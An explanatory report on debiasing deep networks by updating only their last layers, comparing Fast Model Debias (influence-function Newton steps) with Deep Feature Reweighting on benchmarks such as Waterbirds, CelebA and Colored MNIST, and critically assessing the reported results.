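# Removing bias from a deep network by updating only its last layers

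## Bias, layers and what it means to retrain only the end of a network

A deep neural network that classifies images or text often picks up cues that accompany the right answer in its training data but don't determine it. For example, a network trained on photographs of celebrities may label women blond and men dark-haired because most of the blond people in the photographs are women. One remedy is to collect better data and retrain the whole network, but this is expensive, and sometimes the original data are no longer available. A cheaper remedy is to change only the last layer or last few layers. How many layers to change is unclear. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared updating the last one, two and three layers of a small network. Updating two layers gave higher accuracy than updating one, and updating three gave the lowest accuracy.

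When a small change at the end of a network removes a bias, the network may have stored the bias there. Whether we can conclude this depends on what "bias" means and on what changing the last layers can reveal.

### Feature extractor and head

A deep classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers. Every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled examples to reduce the error. It usually aims to minimise the average error over all training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or, in this report, "standard training".

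The final layer, called the head, is linear. For each class, it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products, and the network predicts the class with the highest total. Everything before the head is the feature extractor, and the numbers it passes to the head are the penultimate features. ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image network common in this research, has 2,048 of them, so a two-class head has about four thousand weights, while the feature extractor has more than twenty million.

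Freezing a layer means holding its weights fixed while others change. Retraining a layer means discarding its weights and learning new ones from a fresh start, whereas fine-tuning continues from the weights already there. So last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor, throws away the head and trains a new one, which amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the penultimate features. Fine-tuning the last k layers keeps the trained weights as a starting point and changes only the final k layers. (Most of the image networks in these studies also have an earlier history. Their first training was on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of their features predate the biased data.)

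### Two meanings of bias

A network can be called biased in two senses. The first is that it relies on a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The cue that does determine the label is the core feature. The second is that it treats groups of people unequally. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses the second sense, counting a model as biased when its performance varies across designated groups.

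The celebrity example shows both kinds of bias because gender is the misleading cue and the errors fall on blond men. This pattern is common. Models can treat gender or race as spurious features and then make systematic errors on minority subgroups, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026). But either kind of bias can occur alone. A bird classifier that relies on the background uses a misleading cue but treats no group of people unfairly. A classifier of abusive comments may be worse at telling abusive comments from harmless ones when they mention a particular group, even if the mention doesn't raise or lower its scores.

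### The recurring datasets

The same five datasets recur throughout this research. Each has a known spurious feature, and researchers group the examples by their label and their value of that feature.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in the training set 95% of each kind appear on their usual background.

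| Waterbirds training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Later papers differ on which size belongs to which group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes in an order that assigns 3,498 to waterbirds on water and 56 to landbirds on water. The original paper, by Sagawa and colleagues, resolves the disagreement by identifying the smallest group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images, as waterbirds on land. If those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, there should be a little over a thousand waterbirds on water, which fits 1,057 and leaves the two other sizes for landbirds. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the same assignment. The mismatch in the 2022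 paper looks like an error in the description and probably affects no measurements, but a reader who trusted it would think landbirds were the rare class.

Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training data, so the average reflects performance on the skewed training mix.

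CelebA consists of celebrity faces. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious feature is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men.

Colored MNIST adds colour to a standard set of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in 95%, 99% or 99.5% of the training images, depending on the version. Kirichenko and colleagues instead merged the digits into five pairs and used five colours, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

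CivilComments holds online comments labelled as toxic or not, where toxic means rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. Borkan and colleagues released nearly two million comments and marked which identities are mentioned in 450,000 of them. The usual version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models under shifts in the data, and tracks eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black. Comments are grouped by the identities they mention, regardless of who wrote them. Some researchers evaluate sixteen overlapping groups (eight identities, toxic or not), while others merge all identities into one yes-or-no feature. With the merged feature, 16.4% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

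MultiNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), contains 433,000 pairs of sentences from ten genres of English. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. In the training split that Sagawa and colleagues made, about 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions.

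### Three measures

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Researchers use it because average accuracy can hide poor results on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that networks given standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training images, so a network can misclassify most of them with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

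Equalised odds is a fairness criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the protected attribute, each 0 or 1. The criterion requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For hair colour, this means the classifier must recognise blond men as often as blond women, and mistake dark-haired men for blond as often as it does dark-haired women. A perfect classifier always meets this criterion. Demographic parity, a rival criterion, requires equal rates of "blond" predictions for men and women. A perfect classifier would fail it on CelebA because a larger share of the women are blond.

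With two labels and two attribute values, worst-group accuracy and equalised odds are both calculated from the same four group accuracies, but they can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that is right 60% of the time in every group satisfies equalised odds and has a worst-group accuracy of 60%. One that is right for 99% of blond women and 90% of everyone else violates equalised odds, even though it is far more accurate for every group.

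Counterfactual bias asks how much the prediction moves when only the biased attribute changes. For an input with attribute a and other content x, Chen and colleagues take the absolute difference

| P(Ŷ | x, a) − P(Ŷ | x, a′) |,

where a′ is the altered attribute, and average it over a set of examples. Zero means that the attribute makes no difference. On Colored MNIST the altered input is easy to make: the same digit in another colour. Faces are harder. For CelebA, Chen and colleagues paired each photograph with one of a different person, of the other gender, who had the same hair label and as many other matching attributes as possible. They acknowledge that these pairs are not strict counterfactuals, and some of the measured difference may come from whatever else distinguishes the two people.

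None of the three measures depends on the network's internal workings. Hardt and colleagues call criteria like theirs "oblivious" because such criteria depend only on the joint statistics of labels, attributes and predictions. They also prove that quite different underlying dependencies can produce identical statistics. Two networks with the same scores on all three measures could have become biased in different layers.

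### When the two meanings coincide

Research on spurious features and research on fairness developed largely separately, and according to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), nobody has yet comprehensively explored what the common fairness criteria imply for removing spurious features. One link is that worst-group accuracy is also a fairness measure when a sensitive attribute defines the groups, as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out.

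*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) links fairness and robustness more tightly. Its example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, where both the disease and the patient's sex affect the image. Suppose the proportion of men among pneumonia patients changes from one hospital to the next, while the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same. A model that uses sex as a shortcut may then do well in one hospital and badly in another. Its average error in any hospital is a weighted average of its errors on four groups: sick men, sick women, healthy men and healthy women. If the distribution of its scores is the same for men and women with the same true diagnosis (a slightly stronger form of equalised odds), then its errors for sick men and sick women are equal, as are its errors for healthy men and healthy women. The average error then doesn't depend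 on the mix of sexes, so it is the same in every hospital. Makar and D'Amour also show that the best predictor with this stability satisfies the fairness criterion.

The argument holds only if the disease affects the image in ways that do not depend on sex. It fails for electrocardiograms, where heart conditions look very different in children and adults. The relationship also changes when the input causes the label, as when environmental exposures lead to heart disease. So a method that removes a shortcut may also produce equal treatment, but only under assumptions about how the data arose.

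### A network with two features

Suppose that the feature extractor outputs just two numbers: a core feature c (the bird) and a spurious feature s (the background), each +1 or −1. The head computes

score = w_c × c + w_s × s

and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. Let standard training produce w_c = 1 and w_s = 2. A waterbird on water (c = +1, s = +1) scores 3, which is right. A waterbird on land (c = +1, s = −1) scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the head calls it a landbird. If 95% of the examples have matching features, this head is 95% accurate on average, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

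If the features stay the same but the weights change to w_c = 2 and w_s = 0.5, the waterbird on land scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the model classifies all four groups correctly.

The new head still depends on the background, though. If the usual logistic function turns scores into probabilities, switching the background changes the probability of "waterbird" by about 0.68 under the old weights and by about 0.11 under the new ones. Worst-group accuracy has risen from 0 to 100% but counterfactual bias has only shrunk, so a repair can be complete by one measure but not by the other.

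Real heads combine thousands of features, and few are as clean as those in this sketch. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar on Waterbirds, where the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### Reading, reliance and repair

The question "Where is the bias?" can have different answers depending on whether it means where someone can read the biased attribute from the network's internal numbers, where the network comes to rely on that attribute, or where a change can repair the output.

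Researchers usually test the first with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of some layer. In the two-feature network, a probe predicts the background perfectly from the penultimate features both before and after the repair, so its accuracy does not distinguish the biased network from the repaired one. A probe can also detect features that the network does not use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then retrained only its last layer to tell coats from dresses, using images with a digit in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The retrained network reached 92.1% accuracy. The original task involved no clothing, so the original network is very unlikely to have relied on the difference between coats and dresses.

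Repair is also weak evidence about where reliance began. If the head keeps its original weights of 1 and 2 but an earlier layer shrinks s to a quarter of its size, the waterbird on land scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and is classified correctly. Changing either the head or the feature extractor therefore fixes the network, so success with one doesn't rule out the other as a source of the reliance. A successful new head does show that the frozen features were good enough.

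Suppose instead that the layer before the head had already merged the two features into a single number, m = c + 2s. The four groups then have m = −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the correct answers in that order are landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird. A linear head can only draw one cut-off along m, so retraining the head alone cannot get all four right, even though m still determines c exactly. Retraining the last two layers could fix this network, because the layer that computes m could stop mixing in the background.

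## The experiment that updated one, two and three layers

Chen and colleagues designed Fast Model Debias (FMD) for trained networks whose owners don't want to retrain them. It borrows from machine unlearning, which began as a response to privacy requests. When a person withdraws their data, the model's owner needs to remove what the model learned from it, preferably without starting over. FMD applies the same idea to examples that make a network rely on a misleading cue. It measures the bias, estimates how much each training example contributed to it, and changes the weights to cancel those contributions.

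### From pairs of images to a change in the weights

The first step needs a small external dataset, D_ex, that pairs each example cᵢ with a counterpart c̄ᵢ that differs in the biased attribute. FMD measures the counterfactual bias, B, across these pairs. Users can choose a threshold above which they treat the model as biased. Chen and colleagues set it to zero, so any measurable change counted as bias.

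The second step uses an influence function, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Training leaves the network with weights θ̂, ideally at the lowest point of the average training loss. Giving an example z_k a little extra weight ε moves that lowest point, and the new weights are approximately

θ̂ − ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k, θ̂).

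Here L(z_k, θ̂) is the loss on the example and ∇L is its gradient, which has one slope for each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how fast each slope changes as the weights move, and its inverse H⁻¹ converts slopes into distances the weights move. With a single weight, a slope of size g shifts the minimum of a loss with curvature h by a distance g/h. The minimum therefore moves further when the curvature is small.

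Multiplying by the gradient of B converts the change in the weights into a change in bias:

I(z_k, B) = −∇B(θ̂) H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k, θ̂).

For counterfactual bias this becomes

I(z_k, B) = −(1/|D_ex|) Σᵢ (∇f(cᵢ) − ∇f(c̄ᵢ)) H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k, θ̂),

where |D_ex| is the number of pairs and f is the predicted probability. (The bracket changes sign for any pair in which the counterpart has the higher probability, because B averages absolute differences.) If the score is positive, extra weight on z_k would raise the bias, so the example is harmful. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about signs. They describe the first formula as the effect of removing z_k, although their derivation adds weight to it, and they print the second without its minus sign.

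They tested the scores on a logistic regression that tells the digits 3 and 8 apart, with each digit mostly in its own colour. The most harmful training images were "bias-aligned", with the digit in its usual colour, and the most helpful were "bias-conflicting", with the digit in the other's usual colour. This is as hoped, because a model can get the bias-aligned images right by using colour alone.

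The third step changes the weights. The simplest version removes the K most harmful examples:

θ_new = θ̂ + Σₖ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k, θ̂).

The sign is now positive because removing an example is the opposite of adding weight to it. This is a Newton step, a direct jump to where the lowest point would be if the curvature stayed the same along the way. A second version replaces each harmful example with its counterpart z̄_k, which has the other value of the biased attribute:

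θ_new = θ̂ + Σₖ H⁻¹ (∇L(z_k, θ̂) − ∇L(z̄_k, θ̂)).

The last version works without the training data. It makes the same swap with the external pairs:

θ_new = θ̂ + Σᵢ H⁻¹ (∇L(cᵢ, θ̂) − ∇L(c̄ᵢ, θ̂)).

The two-feature network from the previous section, whose head had a weight of 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, illustrates the swap. If cᵢ is a waterbird on water and c̄ᵢ is the same bird on land, the gradients of the usual logistic loss are about (−0.05, −0.05) and (−0.73, 0.73). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.68, −0.78), so the step raises the weight on the bird and lowers the weight on the background. Multiplying by H⁻¹ keeps both signs but makes the step much larger. With 95% of the training birds on their usual background, this one pair would move each weight by about 37. The printed formulas leave out the factor of 1/n for removing one example out of n, so a working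 implementation needs some scaling.

FMD's main results come from the version with external pairs, which does not need to score and rank the training examples by influence, as Chen and colleagues note in their appendix. The results therefore show that Newton steps on counterfactual pairs can reduce bias, but they are not evidence that the second step correctly traced the bias to particular training examples. On logistic regression, the version with external pairs was slightly less accurate but much faster. It reached 90.42% accuracy in 0.06 seconds, compared with 90.68% in 37 seconds for removing harmful training examples and 91.18% in 40 seconds for swapping them.

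### Results from updating only the head

In their main experiments on deep networks, Chen and colleagues froze every layer except the head. For Colored MNIST, they used 5,000 external samples and a small network with three hidden layers. The bias ratio in the table is the share of training images in which the digit has its usual colour.

| Bias ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after | Time |
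|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 38.59% | 71.70% | 0.5863 | 0.3027 | 59 s |
| 0.99 | 51.34% | 80.04% | 0.4931 | 0.2042 | 48 s |
| 0.95 | 77.63% | 89.26% | 0.2589 | 0.1189 | 56 s |

The best of three methods that train the whole network reached 71.24%, 80.41% and 90.42% at the same ratios. FMD roughly matched that accuracy and had the lowest bias at every ratio. The three methods took 11 to 30 minutes and used 50,000 training images, though FMD's times exclude training the biased network it starts from.

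On CelebA hair colour, FMD raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-18 (an eighteen-layer image network) from 47.36% to 87.15% in 191 seconds. Average accuracy fell from 94.90% to 93.41%, and counterfactual bias fell from 0.4211 to 0.0717. The best competing method, which minimises the loss on the worst group during training, reached 84.36% worst-group accuracy after eight hours. When the label was "attractive", FMD raised worst-group accuracy from 40.59% to 68.16%.

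The 40-point rise on hair colour is too large to be noise, but the three-point lead over the competing method could be noise. Chen and colleagues report a CelebA test set of 9,867 images. If blond men are as rare there as in the training set, it contains about 84 of them, and an accuracy near 87% measured on 84 images has a standard error of almost four points. The 200 samples for the update also came from the test set, and each blond pair includes a blond man. If Chen and colleagues removed those images before testing, they measured accuracy on even fewer blond men; otherwise, they tested partly on images they had used for the update.

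In the Adult dataset, the task is to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. FMD reduced counterfactual bias with respect to gender from 0.0195 to 0.0005, but it also reduced accuracy from 85.40% to 81.89%. The test set has the same link between gender and income as the training set, so a model that stops using gender loses information that helps it predict income.

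The results for language models were mixed. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one, with 50% as the ideal. FMD moved BERT's gender score from 60.28 to 57.77 and GPT-2's from 62.65 to 60.42, but it moved both models' race scores slightly away from 50. GPT-2's scores after treatment are identical for race and gender, both on this measure and on one of general language ability, which looks like a copying error.

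There are other signs of loose record-keeping. Chen and colleagues report the same accuracy, 65.17%, for an untreated model on Colored MNIST at bias ratios of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. A model should do better when fewer training images follow the misleading pattern, so at least some of these results are probably labeled with the wrong ratio. This casts little doubt on the large effects, but it is a reason not to rely on small ones.

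### Updating more layers

The layer comparison used Colored MNIST again. Chen and colleagues applied FMD to the last one, two or three layers at each bias ratio.

| Bias ratio | Layers updated | Weights updated | Accuracy | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | none | – | 38.59% | 0.5863 | – |
| | 1 | 1,000 | 62.34% | 0.3415 | 3.75 s |
| | 2 | 11,000 | 64.18% | 0.3378 | 439.34 s |
| | 3 | 21,000 | 55.32% | 0.3519 | 504.12 s |
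| 0.99 | none | – | 51.34% | 0.4931 | – |
| | 1 | 1,000 | 71.19% | 0.2757 | 3.75 s |
| | 2 | 11,000 | 74.18% | 0.3134 | 432.86 s |
| | 3 | 21,000 | 61.45% | 0.2949 | 496.44 s |
| 0.95 | none | – | 77.63% | 0.2589 | – |
| | 1 | 1,000 | 86.39% | 0.1849 | 3.98 s |
| | 2 | 11,000 | 87.34% | 0.1902 | 434.25 s |
| | 3 | 21,000 | 86.47% | 0.1914 | 501.24 s |

Every update beat the untreated network on both measures. Updating two layers gave the highest accuracy at all three ratios, one to three points more than updating one. Updating three layers did much worse than updating one at the two higher ratios, where the training data are most skewed, but matched it at 0.95.

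The ranking by bias is different. At ratio 0.99, the two-layer update had the highest accuracy but also the most remaining bias, while the one-layer update had the least bias. One layer also had the least bias at 0.95, and two layers did at 0.995. The two rankings can differ because counterfactual bias only measures how much the prediction changes when the colour changes. A network that gave every image the same prediction would have zero bias and about 10% accuracy. Damage to the network's ability to recognise digits can also make its predictions less sensitive to colour, which may be why the three-layer update had less bias than the two-layer update at 0.99 despite being almost 13 points less accurate. The best depth therefore depends on whether one cares more about accuracy or counterfactual bias, and someone who cares mainly about counterfactual bias would have little reason to update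 more than the head.

The weight counts show how much of the network these updates left unchanged. A head that connects 100 units to ten digit classes has 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights, and a layer between two sets of 100 units has 100 × 100 = 10,000. If we ignore the constant that each unit usually adds, the last one, two and three layers have 1,000, 11,000 and 21,000 weights, as reported. A network with three hidden layers has four layers of weights, so Chen and colleagues never updated the first one, which reads the image. If the images are 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, that layer has 28 × 28 × 3 × 100 = 235,200 weights, more than 90% of the total. The three-layer result is therefore not evidence about updating a whole network, and all three updates worked with whatever colour and shape information the first layer already passed on.

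### How firm the layer comparison is

The main experiment and the layer comparison both update the last layer at ratio 0.99, starting from a network with 51.34% accuracy and a bias of 0.4931. Accuracy after the update is 80.04% in the main experiment but 71.19% in the layer comparison. It is also higher in the main experiment at the other ratios, with 71.70% against 62.34% at 0.995 and 89.26% against 86.39% at 0.95. Chen and colleagues don't explain these differences in the paper or its appendix.

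The layer comparison may have had lower accuracy because it used fewer external samples. It took 3.75 seconds, while the main experiment took 48. Chen and colleagues found that the time grows in proportion to the number of samples and that accuracy keeps improving up to about 5,000 of them. If nothing else differed, 3.75 seconds would correspond to roughly 400 samples. If this guess is right, the deeper updates had to adjust 11,000 or 21,000 weights using a few hundred samples, which makes overfitting likely.

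Some unreported difference in settings changed the accuracy of a last-layer update by almost nine points. That is about three times the advantage of two layers over one, and nearly as large as the drop from one layer to three. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for the comparison, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with a different random start. Testing at three bias ratios partly makes up for this. If depth made no difference and the ratios were independent, the same depth would come first at all three about one time in nine, so the consistent lead of two layers is mild evidence that a second layer helps. The evidence that a third layer hurts is stronger, because the drops at the two higher ratios are large, but it still comes from one small network design on one artificial dataset.

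### Whether the influence function explains the drop

The drop with three layers might come from the formula that FMD uses to update the weights, rather than from where the bias is. Chen and colleagues suggest this in the appendix, where they attribute the drop to inaccurate influence estimates in networks with several layers.

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. This holds for the head if the feature extractor is frozen and the training loss includes a penalty on large weights, because the problem is then regularised logistic regression. It fails as soon as a second layer can change. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers, a and b, outputs a × b for an input of 1. If the correct output is 1, then a = 1 and b = 1 is a perfect solution, but so is a = 2 and b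 = 0.5. The lowest points form a curve along which the loss is flat. The Hessian has a determinant of zero at every point on that curve, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist there. In larger networks the curvature can also be negative in some directions, and along those directions a Newton step moves towards higher loss.

Programmers get around this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of H, called damping. They also approximate H⁻¹, since the computation needed for an exact inverse grows with the cube of the number of weights. FMD makes a further approximation by computing the inverse once and keeping it fixed while the weights change. This made little difference on logistic regression at a bias ratio of 0.95, where accuracy was 85.94%, compared with 86.74% for a version that kept updating the inverse. Chen and colleagues report no such test for two or three layers, where the curvature can change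 much more as the weights change.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example and training again. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found these estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deeper ones. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.95 in a small convolutional network with 2,600 weights, 0.83 in a somewhat larger one and 0.24 in ResNet-50. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, widening a small network from 8 to 50 units also lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

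Chen and colleagues cite this study for their explanation, but it fits their experiment only loosely. Basu and colleagues compared networks of different total depth, rather than varying how many layers of one network the estimate covered. Estimates were still good for their small six-layer convolutional network, and on Iris the error became particularly large only beyond five layers. By that standard, three layers should not be a problem. The width of 100 units might be, but then the two-layer update should suffer too, since it already includes a layer of 100 by 100 weights.

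Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found no strong relationship between a network's depth and the errors in influence estimates. The errors rose sharply between linear and nonlinear models. Influence estimates matched retraining closely for regularised logistic regression. For a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, their correlation with retraining from scratch was −0.55, and with further training from the existing weights it was only 0.22. If the same pattern held in FMD, the estimates should already have been poor with two layers, yet updating two layers gave the best accuracy.

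The explanation can still fit the results if the extra flexibility outweighed the estimation error when two layers were updated, but not when three were. That may be what happened, but two opposing effects of unknown size can fit almost any pattern of results, so the fit is not much evidence for the explanation.

Bae and colleagues found that influence functions in deep networks accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. In the same two-hidden-layer network, the estimates correlate at 0.98 with the result of a procedure that raises the loss on the removed example while keeping the network's weights and its other predictions close to what they were. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes that the estimates describe a limited amount of fine-tuning on a changed loss, and that they become less accurate as training continues.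 FMD only needs to reduce bias without destroying accuracy, and a local adjustment could do that. A poor match with retraining from scratch therefore doesn't by itself show that a two- or three-layer update must fail.

The size of the change is a more direct concern. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the network as linear rose sharply as they removed more examples, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a similar warning for cases where retraining would move the weights far. Correcting a strong bias requires a large change. FMD also takes many steps, so errors may add up. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) conjectures that this is why a repeated influence-based correction did worse than a single one in a two-layer network. This could explain why updating the third layer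 hurt most at the two higher bias ratios, where the network had to change most.

Researchers have not settled why the estimates go wrong. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) described the reason as unclear. More recent work is more encouraging about using influence functions to rank training examples. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small language models with and without sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether the estimates picked out relevant sentences. On average they did, though the top-ranked sentences did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. But ranking only requires the scores to be in roughly the right order, whereas FMD's weight update also needs the right direction and size in thousands of dimensions.

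The convexity explanation is plausible, but the layer comparison cannot confirm it. It would have helped to update the same one, two and three layers on the same pairs with ordinary gradient descent, which needs no Hessian, but Chen and colleagues do not report this simple control. If three layers still did worst, the influence function would not be the main cause, and overfitting or damage to useful features would be more likely causes.

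### Later work on unlearning bias

No one appears to have published a repeat of the layer comparison. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) came closest in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, where they reran FMD on a ResNet-18 and compared it with other unlearning methods, but they did not vary the number of layers updated. On a dataset of 200 bird species, where the misleading cue was the bird's distance, they updated only the classifier head. On a dataset of everyday objects, where they had added a red patch to half of the bird images, they fine-tuned the network on images with the patch masked, using a training loss instead of the Newton step. They left FMD out on CelebA because counterfactual faces are hard to make, although Chen and colleagues had used approximate pairs.

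Other methods make the update smaller or avoid the deeper layers. *IMU* (2025), a general unlearning method, confines its influence calculation to the classifier layer because estimates for whole deep networks are brittle. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits just one weight. Outside debiasing, *Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) reports that changing only the classification layer to forget a class gave better accuracy than changing the whole network. Its method relies on adversarial examples and on copying another model's outputs, so the influence function can't be the reason. Although the task is different, this result suggests that deeper updates can do harm for reasons unrelated to Hessians.

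Several unlearning methods tune the choice of layers. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) updates one layer and finds that the choice of layer affects how well the model keeps its other abilities. *GROM* (2026), which makes language models forget memorised text, has an adjustable number of edited layers. It scores how directly each layer contributes to the memorised words and uses the scores to pick a block of neighbouring late layers. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) argue that some layers are stable while others are brittle or overfitted, and they make larger changes to the stable ones. If layers differ this much, choosing them by their distance from the output may be too crude.

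*Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) reports that networks trained on biased data forget bias-conflicting examples easily but bias-aligned ones only with difficulty. A network made to forget a whole class may mainly lose its reliance on the misleading cue and keep its knowledge of the class. This would fail a privacy request but is close to the goal of debiasing. The difficulty of forgetting bias-aligned examples is less helpful for debiasing, because FMD is meant to cancel the influence of those examples.

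A head-only update also leaves the penultimate features unchanged, so any colour or gender information in them remains, and retraining the head on biased data could bring the shortcut back. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) proposes a way to detect shortcuts that can return after unlearning. In a talk on FMD, Chen and colleagues said they were still investigating which part of a language model contributes to bias.

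## Experiments that retrain only the last layer

FMD estimates how far to move the weights of an existing head. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, instead retrains the last layer on data in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. DFR needs no influence estimates, so a failure can't come from a poor approximation to the Hessian. This makes it a cleaner test of what the frozen features contain.

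### The procedure

DFR starts with standard training of the whole network on the biased data, and this step needs no group labels. The second step does need them, but only for a smaller set of examples that the network has not trained on. In the main experiments this is the validation set that comes with each benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every example from its smallest group and draw an equal number at random from each of the others. (Reusing training examples here usually works less well.) They run these examples through the frozen feature extractor, rescale each penultimate feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and fit the new head. With two classes, the fit minimises

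Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where zᵢ holds the features of example i, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), w holds the weights of the head and b is a constant.

The two-feature network from the first section shows why balancing the groups helps. In group-balanced data, half of the waterbirds are on land and half of the landbirds are on water, so changing the sign of the background weight w_s leaves the total loss the same. Since the loss is convex, a weight of zero, halfway between the two values, does at least as well as either, and the best head ignores the background. Real features don't separate bird from background as cleanly, and the best head may still give some weight to a feature that responds to both.

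The second term in the formula is an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. Waterbirds has only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 features, so many different heads can fit them perfectly, including some that use the background. The penalty favours heads that use few features. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

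To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the head on half of the validation set and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on the whole set ten times, each time with a new random draw from the larger groups, and average the ten sets of weights. Averaging matters most on CelebA, where a single fit reached about 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

### Results on four benchmarks

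The main competing method is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Waterbirds. It trains the whole network to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. In practice, it gives each group a weight and raises that weight while the group's loss is high. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs group labels only for the validation set.

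| Dataset | Standard training, worst group | Standard training, mean | DFR, worst group | DFR, mean | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 98.1% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 82.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 92.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

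Training a new head alone roughly matches Group DRO on three of the four datasets. On MultiNLI it is three points behind, well beyond DFR's standard deviation of 0.7 points over five runs, so Group DRO probably does have an advantage there from training the whole network. The comparison isn't quite even, because Group DRO uses far more group labels, while DFR fits weights to validation examples that Group DRO uses only for tuning. Spread Spurious Attribute is a closer match to DFR. It uses the labelled validation set to guess the groups of the training examples, then trains the whole network. Its worst-group accuracies, in the order of the table, are 89.0%, 89.8%, 76.6% and 69.9%, so neither it nor DFR is better on every dataset.

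Along with these gains, DFR lowers mean accuracy, again weighted to the training mix, by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. (Another table in the paper gives 89.6% for DFR on CelebA, which would make that loss 5.7 points.) Some loss is expected, as with FMD on the Adult dataset, because a head that doesn't use the background lacks evidence that helps on the usual mix of images.

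On CelebA, accuracy for blond men rose by at least 41 points, but they make up under 1% of the training mix, so their gain raises the mean by only about 0.4 points. The mean still fell by four points, so accuracy on everyone else must have dropped by more than four. The original last layer is therefore better for someone who cares equally about every photograph and expects the same mix in future.

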